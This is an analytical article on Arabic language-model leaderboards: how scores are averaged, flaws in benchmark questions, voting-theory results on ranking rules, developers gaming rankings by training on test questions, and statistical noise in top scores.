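By April 2026 the board listed at least 119 models, and Singh and colleagues found Llama 3.3, formerly first, in ninth place with an average of 74.47. D2IL-Arabic-Qwen2.5-72B now led with 75.86.

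In the discussion thread *It seems this Leaderboard has been abandoned?*, StarscreamDeceptions asked whether version 1 still took new models. The maintainers replied that it had stopped and that developers should submit to version 2. The scores for the 700 models on the old list therefore come from a discarded benchmark suite.

### One test, one seventh

The benchmarks in version 2 differ widely in size. ArbMMLU-HT covers 57 subjects and ArabicMMLU covers 40, while AraTrust, the safety benchmark, is a single set of 522 questions. If the board gave every task and subject equal weight, the two MMLU tests would account for about nine tenths of a model's score and AraTrust for about one hundredth.

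The board's overall average gives each of its seven benchmarks equal weight, 14.3%, however many questions or subjects the benchmark has. Singh and colleagues list the seven scores and the overall average for six models on the board. D2IL's scores are 75.32, 76.82, 89.68, 58.85, 73.96, 77.65 and 78.72, and their mean is 75.86, which matches the listed average. The other five models' listed averages are also the means of their seven scores.

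This stops the large exam collections from dominating the score, but it gives small tests a lot of influence. One AraTrust question has about 27 times the weight of an average ArabicMMLU question. The top seven models, from D2IL in first to Qwen72b-ar-lora in seventh, are within 0.37 points of each other. Fourteen more correct answers on AraTrust would close that gap.

Unlike the second English board, this one doesn't normalise its scores, so guessing still earns points.

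### Models that reason before answering

On multiple-choice tests, version 2 normally scores models the same way the English board did. The harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option and takes the most likely option as the model's answer.

Singh and colleagues argue that this method underrates reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length and choose an option only at the end. The harness scores the model before it has written any of that reasoning.

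Qwen3-32B's results suggest how much damage this can do. It led the board on ALRAGE, where models write their answers, but scored 29.50 on ArbMMLU-HT, barely better than guessing. Its average of 41.17 put it in 119th place. It is hard to believe that a model that could explain passages from Arabic books better than any other on the board had learned almost nothing about any school subject.

The problem also affects models that answer without long reasoning. QIMMA, a later board that also scores models by the probabilities of the answer options, gave Qwen3 235B 37.22 on ArabicMMLU. The same model scored 76.9 on HELM Arabic, where models write the letter of their answer. HELM Arabic had switched off optional reasoning, so extra thinking cannot explain the gap of nearly 40 points. The two boards also used different prompts. In addition, a chat model may begin its reply with a phrase such as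 "The correct answer is", which would give the options a low probability as the first word.

Singh and colleagues avoided the problem in testing their own model, Arabic-DeepSeek-R1, by letting it reason and then extracting the option it chose. The model averaged 80.18, which was 4.32 points more than the leaderboard's top model. But the top model was scored with the old method, so some of that lead may come from the difference in scoring. The comparison with the unmodified DeepSeek-R1, which scored 73.62 in their tests, is more informative.

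### Is the board still current?

It is unclear whether the board was still testing new models in late 2026. Hugging Face's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026), in which TII announced the models that January, ends with a note that TII's score for ALLaM 7B was higher than the board's because TII had tested the newest release, while the board still showed results for an older one. Someone using the board to choose an Arabic model would have underestimated ALLaM and had no way of noticing, because both releases had the same public name.

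Developers still use the suite, but they run it themselves. TII ran it with different software and said that its scores typically differed from the board's by less than one point. TII also announced that its largest model had beaten Llama 3.3, but the margin was 0.43 points (74.90 against 74.47), which could be smaller than the discrepancy between the two sets of scores.

In October 2026 Boukhalfa and colleagues also ran the suite on their own model. They took rival models' scores from HELM Arabic instead of the original board, and cautioned that the comparison was only indicative because HELM Arabic used a different procedure. The suite is therefore still in use, but without its main advantage, which was that one organisation tested every model in the same way.

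### QIMMA's audit of the questions

A team at TII, including three people who had worked on version 2, checked questions one by one for a new leaderboard called QIMMA (Arabic for "summit"), a step missing from both versions of the Arabic board. They gathered 14 benchmarks with more than 52,000 questions, nearly all in native Arabic, and described the results in April 2026.

*Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Two language models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3, checked every question against ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the text was readable, the question clear and the listed answer correct. Native speakers reviewed a question if either model gave it fewer than seven points or the two disagreed strongly.

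The worst results came from ArabicMMLU, which version 2 had adopted as its main native test. Hugging Face's *QIMMA قِمّة* reports that the team discarded 436 of the benchmark's 14,163 questions (3.1%), though in some subjects the share was above 80%. AlQadi and colleagues think the likely cause was careless processing of the source material rather than the subjects themselves. Some questions had no correct option. Across the benchmarks, they also found answer keys that pointed to nonexistent options, unreadably garbled text, and questions about missing tables.

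Koto, Li and colleagues took the questions in *ArabicMMLU* from real school exams to avoid the faults of translation. That worked, but copying the exams into a dataset introduced other faults. Nobody has published a similar audit of ArbMMLU-HT, so the figures don't show whether native or translated questions contain more errors.

The 3.1% is also only a rough estimate, because two features of the audit would make it miss errors. A clearly written question with the wrong answer in the key could fail the criteria for answer correctness and factual accuracy but pass the other eight. Its score of 8 would be above the threshold, so reviewers might never see it. The instructions also told the models to give a question the benefit of the doubt when a fact was uncertain.

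It may also have removed some good questions. The paper says that people reviewed everything the models flagged, but Hugging Face's account says that the team dropped a question immediately if both models rejected it, and that people reviewed only the questions that just one model rejected. By that account, the team removed some of the 436 questions without anyone reading them.

SILMA.AI filtered the questions for its Arabic Broad Leaderboard far more severely. It discarded over half of the initial pool because two models couldn't answer those questions, according to Hugging Face's *ABBL*. People then checked the rest and cut the pool by a further 20%, leaving 470 questions. This process removes many broken questions, but it also removes any sound question that was too hard for both models, and such questions are needed to tell strong models apart.

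QIMMA also includes two programming benchmarks with instructions in Arabic. The team kept all the problems but reworded 145 of 164 in one benchmark (88%) and 308 of 378 in the other (81%). These percentages are not error rates, because some changes only replaced a verb with a more natural one. Others repaired corrupted text or made clear whether a range included its last number. The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard had no programming tests, so these wording problems did not affect its ranks.

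### HELM Arabic and the missing passages

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released HELM Arabic in December 2025 with Arabic.AI, a company whose own model came first. The board uses the same seven benchmarks as version 2, but it gives models no worked examples, labels the answer options with Arabic letters, and has models write their answers. It uses at most 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each subset of a benchmark so that the largest subsets don't dominate.

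Mai and colleagues left out any model whose reasoning they could not switch off. This kept the conditions equal, but the leaderboard therefore omits some of the models people are most likely to consider.

An early finding from HELM Arabic was that open models built for Arabic did worse than general-purpose ones. Mai and colleagues suggested that age might explain this, since the newest of the Arabic models dated from October 2024. Middle East AI News' *Stanford CRFM collabs with Arabic AI for HELM Arabic leaderboard* pointed out that the board had tested Jais models from 2024 and not the Jais 2 family, which came out in December 2025. A few months later, Jais 2 70B had the highest ArabicMMLU score of any model on QIMMA. The HELM Arabic result was accurate for the models tested but already out of date for Arabic models in general.

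On 3 June 2026 Mai and colleagues published a correction to HELM Arabic. The first version had left out the passages that some questions in ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA ask about. Mai and colleagues restored the passages in the second version and say that this changed some scores slightly.

The original announcement still gives results from before the correction, including an average of 78.6 for Qwen3 235B. Boukhalfa and colleagues published the same figure in October 2026. The corrected average might also round to 78.6, but readers of their table cannot tell which version the figure came from.

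Scores from different boards also aren't interchangeable, even when the questions are the same. Singh and colleagues measured an average of 77.87 for GPT-5.1 on the seven benchmarks and reported that the open model Arabic-DeepSeek-R1 had beaten it with 80.18. HELM Arabic gives GPT-5.1 an average of 80.9, which would put it ahead. Most of the difference between the two GPT-5.1 averages comes from ALRAGE and AlGhafa, where HELM Arabic's scores are about 9 and 5 points higher.

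Stanford CRFM has since begun testing more specific uses. Its *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (2026) averages six tasks with equal weight: writing articles, answering three kinds of financial question, and answering legal questions with and without the source text.

### What the corrections mean for earlier ranks

AlQadi and colleagues give scores for the cleaned questions but don't compare ranks before and after cleaning. In the most extreme case, one model would have matched the key on all 436 discarded questions and a rival on none. Removing those questions would then shift the gap between the two models by about 3.2 points on ArabicMMLU, and so by about 0.45 points on the average of seven benchmarks. That is more than the 0.37 points between first and seventh place.

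No real pair of models would differ on every faulty question. Most models probably got many of the same ones wrong, so the true effect on most ranks would be much smaller. But the effect could be larger if the board gives equal weight to ArabicMMLU's 40 subjects, because a subject in which four fifths of the questions are faulty would then count as much as a sound one. That subject alone could shift the gap between two models on ArabicMMLU by 2 points.

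The order of the top seven is therefore very weak evidence of which model is better. Larger differences are more reliable. Jais-family-30B, in 44th place, was more than ten points behind the leader, and no plausible number of bad ArabicMMLU questions could explain that gap. The low ranks of reasoning models are an exception, because the scoring method may have lowered their scores by tens of points on six of the seven tests. On version 1, the least reliable ranks are those of the small models that the AlGhafa fault affected.

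QIMMA's audit covered only two of version 2's seven benchmarks. The team discarded nothing from one of them, AraTrust. The other five, which make up 71% of a model's average, have had no such check.

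## Mathematical results on averaging and manipulation

Hugging Face's leaderboard and version 2 of its Arabic counterpart both ranked models by an average, so a strong result on one test could make up for a weak result on another. A developer could therefore move up by improving on whichever test was easiest. Averaging isn't the only option, and mathematicians have been comparing ways to combine several rankings into one since the eighteenth century, mostly because they were interested in elections.

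Results about voting apply to leaderboards if we treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. If model A scores higher than model B on a test, that test counts as one vote for A over B.

### Five rules, one set of scores

Suppose three models have taken the same five tests.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 68 | 80 |
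| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 73 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Between A and B, the mean ranks B higher, 73 to 68, because A loses more on tests 4 and 5 than it gains on the other three. Four other common rules rank A higher.

The median is the middle score when a model's scores are sorted. With an even number of tests there are two middle scores, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the higher one. The median does not depend on how low the scores below the middle are. Model A could score 0 on tests 4 and 5 and its median would still be 80.

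Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and prefers the one that does better on more tests. A beats B on three tests and loses on two, so A wins. The size of each lead doesn't matter, so A's 5-point leads count as much as B's 20-point leads.

A model's mean win rate is the average share of rivals that it beats. When A and B are the only two models on the board, A has a mean win rate of 60% and B has 40%. This rule also leaves out the size of each win.

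The Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections, gives a model one point on each test for every model it beats. A has 3 points and B has 2. If there are no ties, the Borda count gives the same order as the mean win rate, because a model's mean win rate is its Borda total divided by the number of rivals times the number of tests. Gordienko and colleagues mention one leaderboard that uses the Borda count directly, MTEB, which ranks programs that turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search.

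### How a third model can reorder the first two

Adding C, which comes last under all five rules, makes the order A, B, C on tests 1 to 3 and B, C, A on tests 4 and 5.

A gets 2 Borda points on each of three tests and none on the other two, for a total of 6. B gets 1 point on each of those three tests and 2 on each of the other two, for a total of 7. B has overtaken A, although nobody has retested either model. B's mean win rate has risen from 40% to 70%, while A's is still 60%.

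This happens because the Borda count uses the number of models ranked between two others as a rough measure of the distance between them. On tests 4 and 5, C ranks between B and A, so B now leads A by two places instead of one. No model ranks between A and B on the other tests. The mean, the median and the pairwise comparison of A with B don't change, because none of them uses C's scores.

On a live leaderboard, this could happen whenever a model is added. One addition has little effect on a long list. On a board of 22, it changes any other model's mean win rate by less than five percentage points. But additions accumulate, and a developer could also make them deliberately. C beats A on the same tests that B does, but by smaller margins, as one might expect of a smaller model from B's developer. If that developer submitted C, B would take first place without having improved.

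HELM, the Stanford family of leaderboards that includes HELM Arabic, once used the mean win rate. According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM chose it because its tests were scored differently, and averaging numbers on different scales is problematic. In March 2025 Mai and colleagues switched to the mean score for a new board, HELM Capabilities, which tested 22 models on five benchmarks. They said the mean win rate depends on which models are on the list, as in the example with C, and that small changes in scores can reverse ranks.

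One of the five benchmarks, GPQA, has 448 questions, so three more correct answers add 0.7 points to a model's score. If four rivals were ahead on GPQA by less than that, the model would pass all of them, and its mean win rate over the five benchmarks would rise by almost 4 percentage points, while its mean score would rise by only 0.13 points.

The return to averaging brought back the problem of scale. Mai and colleagues rescaled the one benchmark marked from 1 to 10 so that all scores lay between 0 and 1. This doesn't give the tests equal influence, as their later leaderboard for long documents shows. Scores on its summarisation test ran only from 0.110 to 0.176, while those on one of its question-answering tests ran from 0.35 to 0.70. Rising from worst to best on the summarisation test would raise a model's overall average by 0.013, compared with 0.070 on the question-answering test. Llama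 4 Scout was the best of 11 models at summarising but came eighth overall. Hugging Face's normalisation would not have helped, because it corrects for guessing and not for the spread of scores.

HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, so another rule change now seems unlikely.

### Arrow's theorem

It would be natural to hope for a cleverer rule that uses only ranks and avoids all of these problems. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there isn't one. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem for leaderboards. With at least three tests and three models, no rule that turns the tests' rankings into one overall ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

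- No single test decides the overall order by itself.
- If A beats B on every test, A ranks above B overall.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests rank those two models.
- The rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of test results.

The Borda count and the mean win rate violate the third condition, as adding C showed. Zhang and Hardt give a similar example with nine tests, in which adding a fourth model breaks a tie between the two leaders.

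Pairwise majority breaks the fourth condition. Suppose one test ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no model is first. A board could avoid this by ranking models on only one test, but that would break the first condition.

The theorem doesn't apply to the mean, which uses the scores themselves. But adding scores makes sense only if a point on one test is worth about as much as a point on another. Zhang and Hardt note that a test with unusually large differences between models can dominate the average, which brings the mean close to the one-test rule that Arrow's first condition excludes. Progress on an easy test also raises the mean more than progress on a hard one, if points on the easy test are easier to gain.

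Arrow's theorem concerns what can happen with some set of results, and a particular leaderboard may never have such results. Gordienko and colleagues checked two large sets of real scores, one of them covering 4,507 models. In each they found a single model that beat every other model on a majority of tests. Pairwise majority would therefore have produced a clear winner in both, although lower-ranked models could still have beaten one another in a circle.

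### Varied tests and steady rankings

Arrow's theorem is not quantitative, so Zhang and Hardt could not use it to calculate how unstable real leaderboards are. They measured the instability of 18 benchmark collections, seven that average their scores and eleven that use win rates.

They calculated each collection's diversity, or how much its tests disagree about the order of the models. Diversity is 0 if all the tests give the same order and 1 if the orders are as different as random ones. They then looked for the change that would most disturb the overall ranking without altering the order of the models on any one test.

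For the collections that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt tested the effect of adding models. They ranked the top fifth of each collection's models among themselves, then had a program search for the weaker models whose addition would change that ranking most. In more than half of the collections, at least one model moved by half the length of the ranking or more. In most collections this is a small move, because seven of the eleven test image generators and cover only 26 models each, so the top fifth is about five models and half the ranking is two places.

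Adding models does not change an average, so for the other seven collections they replaced part of a test's answer key with random answers. If 40% of the key is random, a 10-point gap between two models shrinks to about 6 points, but the better model should still be ahead. In the overall average, this has the same effect as reducing the test's weight by 40%, so the experiment measures how much a ranking depends on the weights.

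The first suite of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, the highest of the seven. Among its top 100 models, the most disruptive set of weights reversed the order of 54% of all pairs and moved one model about 85 places. GLUE, an older collection of language tests that are mostly alike, had a diversity of 0.16, and 11% of its pairs changed order. Diversity and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96 across the averaged collections and 0.61 across the win-rate collections.

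The search could randomise about 99% of a test's answer key, which amounts to deleting the test. When at least half of every key had to stay intact, 13% of the pairs on Hugging Face's board were still reversed, and one model moved about 45 places. Few people would be sure enough of one set of weights to reject another that counts some tests half as much.

Using only the top 100 of thousands of models also made the board look less stable. Models near the top have similar averages, so one that does better on one test usually does worse on another. This increases the disagreement between tests, and small changes can reverse the order. A good large model would stay ahead of a poor small one under almost any weights, but most people read the top of the list, where the choice of weights can decide which model comes first.

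Zhang and Hardt found the trade-off between variety and stable rankings in existing benchmarks, but they did not prove that every benchmark must have it. A suite that repeats the same test 100 times has a perfectly stable ranking and no variety, while a suite of 100 tests with random scores has the greatest variety and a meaningless ranking. The real benchmarks did no better than a straight line between these two extremes. Someone may yet design a suite that does better, though it is hard to see how tests that disagree could produce a ranking that doesn't depend on how much each test counts.

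### How many tests a cheat must train on

None of the examples so far involves cheating. Gordienko and colleagues study what happens when a developer deliberately trains a model on the questions from some of a leaderboard's tests, and how many tests the developer must train on to reach first place.

For rules that use only ranks, raising a model's position by training on tests is the same problem as a form of election bribery. The briber pays some voters to move one candidate up their lists without reordering the others, just as training on a test moves one model up that test's ranking. An older theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite shows that with three or more candidates, every reasonable voting rule is open to some manipulation, so the interesting question is how much effort the manipulation takes.

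Under the Borda count and the mean win rate, finding the smallest set of tests to train on is NP-hard, so in the worst cases the computing time can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. This difficulty gives a leaderboard very little protection. Gordienko and colleagues found the exact answer for each of 4,507 models with standard software. A cheat also doesn't need the smallest set, and a known fast method finds one that is at most one and a half times as large, plus one test.

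For the mean, the answer takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Let m be the number of tests and d the deficit, the number of points by which the model's average trails the leader's. Let G1 be the most points the model could gain on any one test, G2 the next most, and so on. The developer must train on k tests, where k is the smallest number for which:

G1 + G2 + … + Gk ≥ m × d

A model that scores 88, 90, 85, 91, 86 and 70 on six tests averages 85. If the leader averages 88, the model needs 6 × 3 = 18 more points in total, from any of the tests, to match it. The model could gain up to 30 points on the last test, so training on that test alone is enough (k = 1). Its score there would only have to rise from 70 to 88, which would look ordinary beside the other five scores. A model with 85 on every test would have the same average but could gain at most 15 points on each, so its developer would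 have to train on two tests.

The same arithmetic applies to the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard. In April 2026 Llama 3.3 averaged 74.47 over seven benchmarks, 1.39 points behind the leader, so it needed 9.7 more points in total to catch up. Because its average was 25.5 points short of 100, it had at least that much room to improve on one or more benchmarks. Raising its score on a single benchmark could therefore have put it first. The same is true of any model within four points of the leader. There is no sign that anyone did this with Llama 3.3, but a plain average of seven tests makes it possible for dozens of developers.

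Under the median, a developer only needs to raise enough scores to the best rival's median, and gains on other tests do not help. Under pairwise majority, the model has to do at least as well as each rival on half of the tests. Perfect scores on about half of the tests always secure first place under both rules, however weak the model is on the rest, but may not be enough under the mean win rate.

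Gordienko and colleagues calculated the required number of tests for every model in two sets of published results. One was HELM's results for 22 models on MMLU, with each of the 57 subjects treated as a separate test. The other was the Open LLM Leaderboard's results for 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the number for the median model.

| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
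|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Many of the 4,507 models were variants from the same account. When Gordienko and colleagues kept only the best model from each of the 718 accounts, the figure for the mean win rate fell from 22 to 21 and the other figures stayed the same.

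A typical model is in the middle of the list, however, and its developer has little hope of first place. The developers most likely to be tempted to cheat are those whose models are already near the top. On MMLU, three of the 22 models, including the leader, could be first under the mean with training on five subjects or fewer. Only the leader could be first under the mean win rate or pairwise majority. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could be first with training on five tasks under the mean, 22 under the mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. For models near the top, then, pairwise majority was at least as hard to cheat as the mean win rate, even though it looks much weaker in the table.

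The figures are also calculated as if MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard were each a separate leaderboard. On Hugging Face's board, BIG-Bench Hard was one of six benchmarks, so each of its tasks had less than 1% of the total weight.

### Assumptions that favour the cheat

Gordienko and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make cheating easy. A model that trains on a test gets a perfect score on it and loses nothing on any other test, and no rival improves in the meantime. They point out that in reality, leaked questions may raise a score only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks. Perfect scores on 16 subjects would also attract attention.

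The assumption of perfect scores affects some rules much more than others. Suppose there are 24 tasks, the leader scores 70 on each, and a typical model scores 45. The model needs 24 × 25 = 600 more points to match the leader's total. A perfect score adds 55, so 11 tasks are enough. On each of these tasks the model finishes 30 points above the leader, which offsets its 25-point deficit on each of the others. If training on the questions raised its score only to 75, each task would add 30 points and the developer would need to train on 20 tasks.

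Under the mean win rate, a model gains nothing by scoring higher than it needs to take first place on a task. Suppose the leader beats 95% of models on each of 24 tasks and the typical model beats half. Taking first place on a task raises the typical model's win rate there from 50% to 100%, whether it scores 75 or 100. To catch the leader, it must gain 24 × 45 = 1,080 percentage points in total. At 50 points per task, its developer must train on 22 tasks in either case. With these invented but plausible numbers, the difference between the two rules shrinks from 11 tasks to 2 when cheating no longer produces perfect scores. Gordienko and colleagues leave partial gains to future work, so nobody knows how far the difference would shrink on the real results.

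Their calculations also keep the list of models fixed, so they don't cover the trick of submitting a weaker sibling model, which can raise a model's mean win rate but doesn't affect its mean score. HELM was fairly safe from this trick because its operators chose which models to test, but a board with an open submission queue, like Hugging Face's, would have been vulnerable. So although the mean win rate is the hardest of these rules to game by training on the tests, it may be the easiest to game by submitting many models.

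### Learning from repeated scores

A developer who can't see a board's questions can still learn about them from its scores. If a board has 1,000 hidden true-or-false questions and a team submits 100 sets of random answers, the best set will score about 54% by luck alone.

The team can do better by combining them. It reverses every set that scored below 50%, changing true to false and false to true. Then, for each question, it takes the answer that most of the 100 sets give. This combined set will score about 60% on the board, although the team knows nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new questions. The method works because each reply from the board contained a little information about the hidden answers, and combining the sets adds that information up.

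Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a remedy for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many versions of a program, in *The Ladder*. Organisers already limited the number of submissions and rounded the published scores, but without a clear theory of how much either step helped. The Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Most of the 100 random sets would then produce no new information, so the team could not tell which ones to reverse.

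Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder gives accurate results even when a team bases each submission on all the earlier replies. The guarantee covers only the score of each team's best submission so far. This restriction matters because another theorem had shown that methods like theirs cannot meet a very similar standard of accuracy. They also tested the Ladder against practical attacks and on real submissions from Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions.

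A team can weaken this protection by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives the number of test questions the Ladder needs to keep its error within a limit ε when there are M accounts. Leaving out slower-growing factors, this number is proportional to M / ε³, so going from one account to ten multiplies it by ten, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by eight.

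The Ladder suits a prize contest better than a public leaderboard of language models. Leaderboard readers want a score for every model, including a small, cheap one that its developer never expected to beat the last release. A leaderboard also has no clear equivalent of a team. Hobbyists on the Open LLM Leaderboard merged one another's models, so many separate accounts were in effect learning from the same feedback. That leaderboard's questions were also public, a problem the Ladder cannot fix.

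### Developers' incentives

Whether a developer cheats probably depends on what rivals do and how the operator designs the test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), whose work Gordienko and colleagues describe briefly, model this as a two-stage game. The operator chooses how to test the models, and then competing developers decide how much to spend on improvements that help only on that test. Chen and colleagues study whether this game has an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone, and whether the resulting ranking reflects the models' underlying ability.

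An invented example shows why there may be no stable outcome. Model A's true score is 70 and model B's is 68. Either developer can pay 3 for special practice that adds 5 points, and first place is worth 10 to each. If neither pays, B's developer can take the lead by paying, for a net gain of 7. A's developer then does best to pay as well, which returns A to first place. B's developer has now spent 3 for nothing and would rather stop. Once B's developer stops, A's developer no longer needs to pay either, and the cycle can start again.

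When both developers pay for special practice, the models are ranked correctly but both scores are 5 points too high. When only B's developer pays, B ranks first even though it is the weaker model. The operator could prevent both outcomes by choosing a test on which special practice adds only 1 point. B could not catch up on that test, so neither developer would have a reason to pay.

Predicting what developers will actually do from a game like this requires knowing what first place is worth, what the practice costs and how likely the developer is to be caught. Developers seldom publish such figures, and those of the leading closed models keep their training data secret. The number of tests a developer would need to cheat on is not evidence that anyone has cheated, because for the typical model under the mean it is 16 MMLU subjects whether every developer trained on MMLU or none did.

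These models of manipulation also assume that somebody decides to manipulate. The GreenNode developers may not have decided to, since they may have inherited leaked questions through a merge.

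## Recalculating published scores: hidden weaknesses and uncertain ranks

Anyone can check how much a leaderboard's aggregation rule matters by putting its published scores in a spreadsheet, changing the weights or leaving out a test, and ranking the models again.

QIMMA, the Arabic leaderboard whose team audited its questions, is well suited to recalculation because AlQadi and colleagues give every model's score on all 14 benchmarks. Their main table compares 14 models. Jais 2 70B, an Arabic model, comes first with an average of 65.81, and Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 72B is second with 65.75. (Two models in their longer list of 46 have higher averages than either.) The paper's text gives the gap as about 0.25 points, but the averages in the table differ by 0.06.

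A 0.06-point gap in the average over 14 benchmarks adds up to less than one point. Qwen would have come first if it had solved two more of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, one of the two programming benchmarks.

### Seven subject areas, two possible leaders

AlQadi and colleagues also group the benchmarks into seven areas and give each model's average in each area.

| Area | Benchmarks | Jais 2 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Jais's lead |
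|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 3 | 81.95 | 72.94 | +9.01 |
| STEM | 3 | 73.64 | 72.41 | +1.23 |
| Law | 2 | 70.69 | 67.11 | +3.58 |
| Medicine | 2 | 51.84 | 47.13 | +4.71 |
| Safety | 1 | 90.23 | 88.51 | +1.72 |
| Coding | 2 | 31.58 | 54.98 | −23.40 |
| Poetry | 1 | 56.13 | 57.51 | −1.38 |

Jais and Qwen have nearly equal averages, 65.81 and 65.75, which don't show how far behind Jais is in coding. Jais leads in five of the seven areas, but it solved 32 of the 164 problems in HumanEval+ and 165 of the 378 in the other programming benchmark, while Qwen solved 61 and 275.

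The overall average gives each benchmark the same weight, so culture, with three benchmarks, counts three times as much as poetry, with one. It would be just as reasonable to give each area the same weight:

Jais: (81.95 + 73.64 + 70.69 + 51.84 + 90.23 + 31.58 + 56.13) / 7 = 65.15

Qwen: (72.94 + 72.41 + 67.11 + 47.13 + 88.51 + 54.98 + 57.51) / 7 = 65.80

Qwen is now first by 0.65 points. The order reversed mainly because the weight of culture, where Jais has its biggest lead, fell from three fourteenths to one seventh. Coding did not cause the reversal, because its weight is one seventh in both calculations.

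Other weights move the two models much further apart. Without the coding benchmarks, Jais leads by 71.52 to 67.55. If coding makes up half of the total and the other twelve benchmarks share the rest equally, Qwen leads by about ten points. Recalculating the scores shows that first place depends on the weights, but the right weights depend on what someone wants the model to do. A software company may care almost entirely about the coding score, which a publisher of Arabic history books has no reason to consider.

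Uneven weights can also hide weaknesses within a single benchmark, if most of its questions are on one subject. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) gives the example of a model that is good at biology and outranks a better all-round model on a test that is mostly biology. It proposes that leaderboards publish a second figure, called Harmony, which measures how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subjects. An uneven result would warn readers that the average might be hiding weak subjects, though a model that is equally bad at everything would also look even.

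### Does a score of 0.02 measure poetry?

Further down QIMMA's table, Qwen2.5 14B and Fanar-1-9B, an Arabic model from Qatar, have nearly equal averages of 56.98 and 56.78. But on the poetry benchmark, Qwen scored 56.87 and Fanar scored 0.02. On the other 13 benchmarks, Fanar averages 61.14 and Qwen 56.99, so the poetry score alone eliminates Fanar's lead of more than four points.

It is unlikely that Fanar understands almost nothing about Arabic poetry. In the benchmark, models explain verses, and QIMMA scores their explanations with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Even weak answers usually get a fair number of points this way. On a legal benchmark scored the same way, all 46 models scored at least 53, including some with only about one billion parameters.

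The poetry benchmark also requires answers in a particular structure, and if the scoring program can't find the explanations in an answer, it has nothing to compare with the reference. Several pretrained models scored exactly 0.00. One pretrained Qwen model scored 2.91, while the chat version of the same model scored 49.58. Chat training is much more likely to have taught the model to follow a format than to have taught it about poetry. The format was evidently hard to follow, since AlQadi and colleagues discarded 43 questions with faulty reference answers, some of which broke the format.

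Fanar's 0.02 therefore probably reflects the form of its answers. QIMMA publishes every model's answers, so anyone who reads Arabic could check this. The low score would still matter to a company whose software needs answers in a fixed structure, but it would be a poor reason for a teacher to reject Fanar.

The poetry test may also have decided first place. Llama 3.3 70B is third in the main table with 63.96, after scoring only 24.43 on poetry. Without that test it would average 67.00, ahead of Jais with 66.56 and Qwen2.5 72B with 66.38. Jais therefore comes first if every benchmark counts equally, Qwen if every area does, and Llama if someone judges the poetry scores unreliable and excludes them.

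### Why the top score tends to be too high

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, the scores would still depend partly on chance. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, and with a different 164 of the same kind, Qwen2.5 72B's score of 37.20 could easily have been four points higher or lower. A four-point change would move its average across 14 benchmarks by almost 0.3 points, several times the gap between Qwen and Jais.

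Luck tends to inflate the top score on a leaderboard. Suppose ten models would each solve half of all tasks of a certain kind in the long run, and all ten take a test of 500 such tasks. If their luck is independent, the highest score will be about 53.4% on average. The test is fair to every model, but the one in first place is there because it was lucky, so its score is too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

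Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on real leaderboards. They first simulated two models with true scores of 50.0% and 50.5% on a 500-task test. The winner scored 51.5% on average, about 1.2 points above its true score, and the weaker model won 43% of the time.

On a real leaderboard nobody knows the true scores, so Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation with a bootstrap, a method that draws many random samples from the existing results. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a language model, together with the software that lets it edit code, can fix 500 real programming problems. Their copy of the board, from February 2026, had 173 entries. The procedure is as follows:

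1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, putting each task back before drawing the next, so that some come up more than once.
2. Rank all 173 entries on those tasks.
3. Take the entry that comes first and subtract its score on the full 500 tasks from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because luck has less effect on a longer test.
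6. Subtract the result from the leader's published score, and correct every other place in the same way.

Every entry faces the same tasks in each sample, so the samples reflect that some tasks are hard for all entries. The samples are smaller than the full test so that lucky leads are less likely to look real. If two entries are equally good but one is slightly ahead by luck, that entry would tend to stay ahead in samples of 500 tasks. Smaller samples are noisier, so the two entries swap places more often, as they probably would on new tasks.

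The correction lowered the scores of the two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified, both of which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from 79.2% to 78.3%. The third entry fell from 78.8% to 78.2%, leaving it a tenth of a point behind them. In the random samples, the leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third entry came first 26.4% of the time.

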